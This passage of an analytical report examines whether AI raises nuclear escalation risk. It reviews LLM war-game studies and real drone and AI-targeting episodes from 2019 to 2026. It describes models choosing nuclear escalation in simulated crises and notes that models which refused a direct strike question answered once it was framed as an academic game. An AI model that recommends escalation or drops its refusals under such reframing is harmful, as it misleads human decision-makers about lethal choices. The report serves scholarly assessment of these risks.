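Press accounts of the study differ on whether its best-known figure, 95 per cent, is the share of games in which models made nuclear signals or the share in which they used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne gives the figure for both. In his main results, both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games. He later writes that tactical nuclear use, which he defines as any action at level 450 or above, occurred in 95 per cent of games.

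The second figure is misleading because two of the actions above 450 are threats. At 850 a state targets major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it prepares a strategic strike and gives a last warning. A model that jumped straight to 850 would be counted as having used tactical weapons even if it had fired none. The safest reading is that in 20 of the 21 games at least one side either used nuclear weapons or threatened a strategic attack.

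Some other figures differ between the main text and the appendix. The rate at which opponents backed down after actions at or above 450 is 18 per cent in one and 14 per cent in the other. These differences do not change the overall findings, but they are a reason not to rely on exact percentages from 21 games.

### Would a real adviser behave like this?

A model that plays a ruthless leader in a game will not necessarily give ruthless advice to a real one, partly because the game's prompts can encourage ruthlessness. Payne told models in one scenario that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and in another that backing down would make allies defect. These fears are realistic, but a model that acts on them is partly following the prompt, as a human player might.

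How a question is framed can also determine whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one of two countries has nuclear weapons and can win by launching them. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Games may therefore remove a restraint that would operate in ordinary use. But that restraint is unlikely to stop military users, because staff officers run exercises all the time and could easily describe a real crisis as one.

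The experiment was mainly designed to vary the language of the prompt while keeping everything else the same. The paper's full title recommends asking in Japanese, which implies that the language affected how readily models chose a nuclear strike. A model whose advice depends on the language of the question would be a poor adviser to an alliance whose members translate each other's briefings.

The scoring rules are a more serious problem for Payne's study. The side that escalates further gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. Only a simultaneous launch counts as mutual destruction, so a state that launches an all-out attack alone can win. This largely removes second-strike capability, the main reason real leaders don't launch such attacks. The refusal to concede is also less surprising in a game where conceding usually means losing territory.

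All three models played under the same rules but behaved differently, so the rules cannot fully explain their behaviour. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, so the rules evidently allowed restraint, though they rarely rewarded it.

The numerical scale also distorts the measurements. Payne counts an action as matching its signal if the two are within 50 points. A model could announce a formal protest (3) and send troops across a border (50), or announce all-out conventional war (100) and start nuclear signalling (125), and the action would still count as matching. Forecast errors also look small because the ladder reaches 1,000. Claude's average error of 85 points covers most of the distance from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war.

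Deadlines produced the most striking result. Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 reached level 450 in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. A better test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

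Under the rules given to the models, the game would end after a certain turn and whoever was behind would lose, so a last gamble carried little extra risk. The models did not have to answer faster, so this result is also not evidence about decision time. Their situation was closer to that of a leader who expects to lose a war by winter than to that of one who has ten minutes to check a warning.

Differences between models make any general claim about "AI advice" doubtful. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer, but admits he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. Even the reassuring results rest on few games. Claude never chose full nuclear war in 14 games (counting its game against itself twice), but a model with a 19 per cent chance of choosing it in each game would also avoid it in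 all 14 about one time in twenty. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested.

Claude's caution in one game is more informative than its clean record. In the scenario that warned of an imminent nuclear attack, it first returned its forces to their starting positions, explaining that the intelligence was uncertain and that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to prevent. Its doubt resembled Stanislav Petrov's in 1983, but Claude later escalated and won the game.

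### The missing human

In all of Payne's games, the model could launch missiles without human approval. He writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and official policy supports him. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the American defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions.

When a person makes the final decision, the risk of escalation depends on both the model's advice and how the person responds to it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model wrongly recommends escalation in 20 per cent of crises. If officials reject nine out of ten of these recommendations, 2 per cent of crises escalate for this reason. If automation bias leads them to reject only half, the figure is 10 per cent. Simulations such as Payne's are meant to estimate how often a model gives bad advice, but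 they don't measure how often officials would reject it.

Whether officials reject bad advice depends partly on what they can check it against. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Petrov doubted the satellite warning partly because early-warning radars had not picked up any missiles.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin (2026) argue that current AI could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on psychic numbing, in which people's concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. If he and Lin are right, too much advice can do harm even when it is accurate. Their argument is plausible, but the crisis simulations cannot test it because a language model does not tire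 or panic as a president might.

League and Dawson (2026), who criticize AI war games in War on the Rocks, argue that games should still include AI systems because real military staffs will use them. They want researchers to calibrate the AI players, control the variables and run enough games for statistical tests, so that the field can "move beyond anecdote". Payne's study partly meets this standard. It controls much more than RAND's game did, but 21 games are few for seven scenarios and three models, and he had no human players to compare with the models.

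Other recent projects are broadening the tests. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which an AI played Russia against NATO in the Arctic. Its organisers wanted to know whether the AI could pursue consistent aims within limits on escalation and whether experts would find its behaviour realistic. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends testing to proliferation and arms control, where a model's options go beyond how strongly to retaliate.

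### Which links have experimental support?

Both mechanisms consist of several steps, and the experiments support some of them much better than others.

| Mechanism | Step | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Bad machine advice | A model favours dangerous escalation | Fairly good. Several studies have found it with different models, but prompts and rules strongly affect how often it happens |
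| Bad machine advice | A model misreads an opponent's signals | Some. In Payne's games, models mistook accidents for aggression and real warnings for bluffs, but the opponents were also models |
| Bad machine advice | People accept the advice too readily | Partial. Horowitz and Kahn found automation bias among the public, but not in a nuclear crisis |
| Bad machine advice | A leader escalates because of it | None |
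| Loss of decision time | Fast machines escalate before people can stop them | Weak. It happened in RAND's game, which had to assume how the machines would behave |
| Loss of decision time | A government gains by handing decisions to machines | Mixed. Automated threats had some effect on the British public and MPs |
| Loss of decision time | Leaders with less time make worse nuclear decisions | None. Payne's deadlines limited the length of the game and not the time to think |

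The argument that bad machine advice could lead to escalation is therefore better supported than in 2018, when Geist and Lohn could only argue that commanders might come to trust a machine. The argument that losing decision time could lead to escalation has gained less support, and the best new evidence concerns a government that deliberately gives up its time.

The most useful next experiment would put experienced officials in a simulated crisis and give them sound machine advice, flawed machine advice or none. Half would have ten minutes to decide, and the other half would have several hours. This would test the two steps that have no support, and it would need no new technology.

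## Evidence from wars and crises since 2019

Since 2019, governments have used drones and AI against real opponents, some of them nuclear-armed. There is enough public evidence on five episodes to compare what the machines did by themselves, who made the decisions, how fast events moved, and whether the technology caused escalation.

| Episode | Autonomy or AI | Who decided | Speed | Escalation because of it? |
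|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran shoots down an American drone, June 2019 | None that mattered | Iranian forces fired. President Trump planned a strike and cancelled it | About a day | No. The lack of a crew helped Trump to hold back |
| Ukrainian drones attack Russian early-warning radars, May 2024 | No AI reported | Ukrainian military intelligence | Two attacks within days | Russian threats, no nuclear use |
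| India and Pakistan fight, May 2025 | Loitering munitions, possibly including autonomous ones | Both governments | Four days | Possible but unconfirmed |
| Ukrainian drones attack Russian bombers, June 2025 | Autopilot, and possibly AI help with aiming | Ukraine's security service and president | 18 months of planning | No nuclear use |
| The United States strikes Iran, February to April 2026 | Software that helped choose targets | American commanders, on the administration's orders | Target lists in minutes | No sign of it, but over-reliance on AI may have contributed to a deadly mistake |

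### Does losing a drone restrain or provoke?

In 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4, a large unarmed surveillance drone. Washington said it was in international airspace, which Iran disputed. Trump prepared strikes on three Iranian sites, then stopped them. According to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019), he wrote that a general had told him 150 people could die, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

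Accounts differ on how close Trump came to launching the strike. He wrote that he stopped it ten minutes beforehand, but told NBC that he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air. A senior official quoted by The Iran Primer, a reference site on Iran, said planes were in the air and ships in position when the order to stand down came.

The War Zone's *Here's Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran* (2019) reported Iran's claim that it had spared a crewed American aircraft around the time it shot at the uncrewed one. If so, the lack of a crew made Iran more willing to shoot and Trump more willing not to retaliate. Woodhams and Borrie had described both effects at UNIDIR a year earlier.

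Both governments had reasons to tell the story this way, since Iran wanted to look restrained and Trump had to explain a reversal. His explanation is still fairly good evidence that leaders find it easier not to retaliate for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crew. It is not evidence that drones make crises safer overall, because Iran might not have fired at all if the Americans had sent only crewed aircraft, and Trump would then have had no reason to order a strike.

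The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 involved far more drones but is harder to interpret. After gunmen killed tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries fought until 10 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* calls it their most serious military crisis in decades and warns that the public data have severe problems.

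The fighting involved drones from 8 May. The BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* (2025) reports that India accused Pakistan of sending waves of drones and missiles at three military bases, which Pakistan denied. Pakistan said it had shot down 25 Indian drones, and India did not comment publicly. Denial and silence are easier when no pilot can be captured and shown on television. They may make it easier for a government to stop fighting, but they also make its intentions harder for the other side to read.

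Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* concludes that drones and loitering munitions complicated how both militaries interpreted the escalation ladder. For example, India could present the drone attacks on radars as a limited step that risked few lives, while Pakistan could see them as an attempt to blind its air defences before a bombing raid. Both interpretations would be reasonable, and Pakistan would have to choose between them before it knew whether any bombers were coming.

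It is plausible that drones made the crisis between India and Pakistan more dangerous, but the public evidence does not establish this. India had attacked Pakistan with other weapons before the drone exchanges began. It is also hard to tell whether drone losses restrained either government, because both were responding to much more than those losses.

The drones also achieved little against radars. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*, the number of air-defence systems they disabled was almost negligible compared with the number of drones India launched. Long-range anti-radar missiles may open the next conflict instead, according to the article. This would probably be worse for stability, because missiles arrive much faster than drones and leave less time to work out what an attack means.

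Pakistan's reaction so far is somewhat reassuring. A year after the fighting, Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the country seemed to be strengthening its conventional forces rather than lowering its threshold for using nuclear weapons.

### Attacks on nuclear-related assets

Ukraine has twice carried out the kind of attack that writers on entanglement feared, first on Russia's early-warning radars and then on its bombers.

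*Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) describes drone attacks on two radar sites, at Armavir near the Black Sea and at Orsk near Kazakhstan. Satellite pictures showed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir. At Orsk, they showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar. Ukrainian military intelligence ran both operations, according to the Kyiv Independent, and the drone that attacked Orsk reportedly flew 1,800 kilometres. None of these accounts mentions AI. The attacks depended on range, and a government with suitable missiles could have made them without drones.

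Anonymous Ukrainian sources said that the radars at Armavir and Orsk monitored Ukrainian forces, but Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, doubted that this justified the attacks. He calculated that the Armavir radar covered only a small part of the war zone, including Crimea, though it could probably detect some of the American-supplied ballistic missiles that Ukraine was firing there. The Orsk radar was too far away to help Russia in Ukraine.

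Acton saw a risk that Russia, if it trusted its warning system less, would be quicker to launch on a false alarm. He also saw a risk that Russian leaders would suspect Washington of ordering the attacks to prepare for a nuclear war. He did not believe Washington had done so, but the senator Dmitry Rogozin publicly speculated that the United States might have known about the attacks or even directed them.

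Russia's published policy made the second danger more serious. The War Zone's *Strike on Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is a Big Deal* notes that the Armavir attack could meet the conditions for nuclear retaliation that Russia had set out in 2020. The United States expressed concern to Ukraine. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, threatened an "asymmetrical response", but no nuclear response followed.

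A year later, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked the bombers in Operation Spiderweb. Its security service, the SBU, had smuggled about 150 small drones into Russia inside wooden cabins on lorries, which unwitting Russian drivers parked near the bases. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, 117 drones took off and hit aircraft at four bases. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that an attack on a fifth base, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

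Ukraine first claimed to have hit 41 Russian aircraft. Yamada, a Japanese air force officer, notes that press reports based on videos and satellite images later put the confirmed number destroyed or damaged at about 12. These were still serious losses. The bombers launched conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities but were also part of Russia's nuclear forces, so an attack intended to stop the conventional raids also weakened Russia's nuclear deterrent.

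The press often exaggerated the autonomy of these drones. Firstpost used the headline *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* (2025), but the SBU statement it quoted described a combination of AI algorithms and manual control. An SBU source told Ukrinform's *Source* only that people controlled the drones remotely in real time.

The technical details reported by CSIS fit this more modest description. Operators outside Russia flew the drones over Russian mobile-phone networks, watching through webcams. An open-source autopilot kept each drone stable when the signal lagged. CSIS thinks image-recognition software probably helped the operators aim at weak points such as fuel tanks, but acknowledges that nobody has publicly confirmed autonomous strikes. People chose the targets and had 18 months to plan the attack, so faster machine decisions contributed little to it.

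Russia did not respond to Spiderweb with nuclear weapons either. The two operations are good evidence that a nuclear-armed state can lose nuclear-related equipment to drones without using nuclear weapons, even when its doctrine appears to allow their use. They are much weaker evidence that such attacks are safe. If the attacks on Armavir, Orsk and the bombers had each carried an independent 20 per cent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been about a 50 per cent chance that none led to it.

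Russia was also less vulnerable than the states that worried RAND and SIPRI most. Its warning system had spare capacity, and losing some bombers did not threaten its ability to retaliate because it still had missiles in silos, on lorries and in submarines. A country with a few dozen nuclear weapons might have reacted very differently.

Ukraine may also have held back. According to Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025), Ukraine apparently did not target Russia's Tu-160 bombers, which Russia had reportedly not used in the war. If Ukraine deliberately spared the aircraft that mattered only for nuclear deterrence, its caution partly explains the lack of escalation.

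The effects could also take years to appear. Soon after the bomber attack, Starchak (2025) warned that the development of Russia's nuclear forces could become harder to predict, with arms-control mechanisms no longer working. This is a problem of arms-race stability, and the absence of a nuclear response in 2025 is weak evidence about it.

### Did AI shorten decisions?

The strongest evidence that AI speeds up war comes from the American campaign against Iran. The United States and Israel struck Iran from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire on 8 April, and the Americans relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, software made by the data company Palantir.

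CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how an operator uses Maven. The system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on one map. Image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets, and analysts check the labels. The operator selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, based on distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator can then order the attack from the same screen. Staff could also use Claude to ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

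The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). People involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry described a smaller speedup to the Los Angeles Times, saying that Maven had reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

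In an earlier exercise, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Together, these sources make a convincing case that AI shortened the preparation of targets. It is less clear how much AI contributed to the campaign's pace, because the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and earlier intelligence work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls Maven a key enabler of the pace but relies on media reports for this claim. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* adds that armed forces had used AI in targeting for years, and that only the scale and pace seemed new in Iran.

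Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration had demanded an overwhelming assault and that this order compressed the time for finalising targets. Maven made the schedule possible, but the machines did not cause the hurry. In the usual argument about lost decision time, by contrast, each side speeds up because it fears the other side's machines.

The consequences of the hurry became clear on the first day, when two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, but walls had separated it from the base by 2017. An intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification went into Maven, which recommended the site as a target for the first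 day.

According to the officials, some staff at US Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to point out old or inconsistent intelligence. This is automation bias in a real war, among professionals rather than the members of the public whom Horowitz and Kahn tested. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The officials and Palantir could both be right, because a program can work as its makers intended while its users expect it to do something else.

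AI was also only one of several causes. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the school before the attack. In March, officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. The later account comes from people closer to the inquiry, but they are anonymous and the Pentagon has not released its report. Nothing published shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, 2026).

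Maven's speed does not seem to have caused the war to escalate. The American and Israeli governments had chosen to start a large war, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer with. According to the Los Angeles Times, Pentagon officials looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the White House's count includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets. Such a plan would look much more dangerous against a nuclear-armed state, because a government that expected to lose contact with its commanders within a day would have a strong reason to use its nuclear weapons early.

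A mistake like the one at Minab would also be more dangerous there. If an old database listed a nuclear storage site as an ordinary barracks, the site could reach the target list in the same way, and hurried staff might approve it without knowing what it was.

### Have autonomous systems set each other off?

None of the five episodes is a confirmed case of autonomous systems escalating against each other. In 2019 only one side had a drone. Ukraine's drones attacked parked aircraft and fixed radars, and the American campaign used software to help people choose targets. This does not show that such an escalation has never happened, because armed forces rarely publish the records that would reveal it.

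India's use of loitering munitions against Pakistani air defences is the best candidate among these cases. *Silent Wings over Vermilion Skies* (Pradhan, 2025) discusses the possible use of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that dives on a radar when it detects a signal, without a person choosing which radar to attack. If an automatic air-defence battery switched on its radar to look for drones, a Harpy might attack the radar, and other batteries might then switch on and fire. This would be close to the feedback that UNIDIR's researchers worried about.

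But it isn't certain that India used the Harpy. Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, mentions reports about a different Israeli weapon, the Harop, and says the details are unclear. The difference matters because an operator can watch through the Harop's camera and choose its target or call off the attack. Even if India did use the Harpy, Indian commanders sent it to attack radars, so an attack on a radar was what they intended.

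To show that machines caused the escalation, researchers would need records of when each radar and weapon acted and what orders people gave in between. They would also have to find an attack that neither government had planned. Neither India nor Pakistan has much reason to release such records, especially if they show a loss of control.

### Were the fears exaggerated?

These events can support the view that researchers exaggerated the danger. Drones damaged Russia's warning system and its bombers, two nuclear-armed neighbours attacked each other with drones for days, and the United States used AI to help select thousands of targets, but no one used a nuclear weapon. In each case political leaders or senior officers kept control of the main decisions, and Trump's cancelled strike suggests that uncrewed systems can sometimes help leaders avoid a war.

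Ukraine continued to attack sensitive Russian forces after Spiderweb. In November 2026 it said it had damaged three MiG-31 jets of the kind that fire hypersonic missiles and, over several months, had struck 16 ballistic-missile launchers (The Straits Times, *Ukraine says it struck a major Russian air base, damaging five planes*). In Kyiv Independent's *From Crimea to Kaliningrad* (2026), the Russia specialist Nona Mikhelidze argues that it is becoming harder to defend the assumption that a nuclear-armed Russia is effectively invincible. Her argument supports scepticism about Russian threats, but Russia may still have a threshold that Ukraine has not yet reached.

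The other view is that the dangerous conditions have not yet arisen. RAND and SIPRI were most worried about a government that feared losing its small nuclear force, had minutes to decide and relied on machines for information about what was happening. Ukraine and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and Russia had a large and varied arsenal. India and Pakistan came closest to these conditions, but there is no public evidence that either used AI in nuclear decision-making, and it is uncertain how autonomous their drones were.

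These cases barely tested machine interaction or lost decision time, so the second view fits the evidence better on both. The first view has more support on entanglement, because events since 2020 have shown that a serious attack on nuclear-related equipment does not lead almost automatically to nuclear use.

Two of the gaps in the evidence may close. The Pentagon could publish its inquiry into Minab, which would show how far its staff trusted Maven. A future war between forces with similar autonomous weapons would provide evidence on how those weapons interact. It will remain much harder to study how leaders would use AI in deciding whether to launch a nuclear strike, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.
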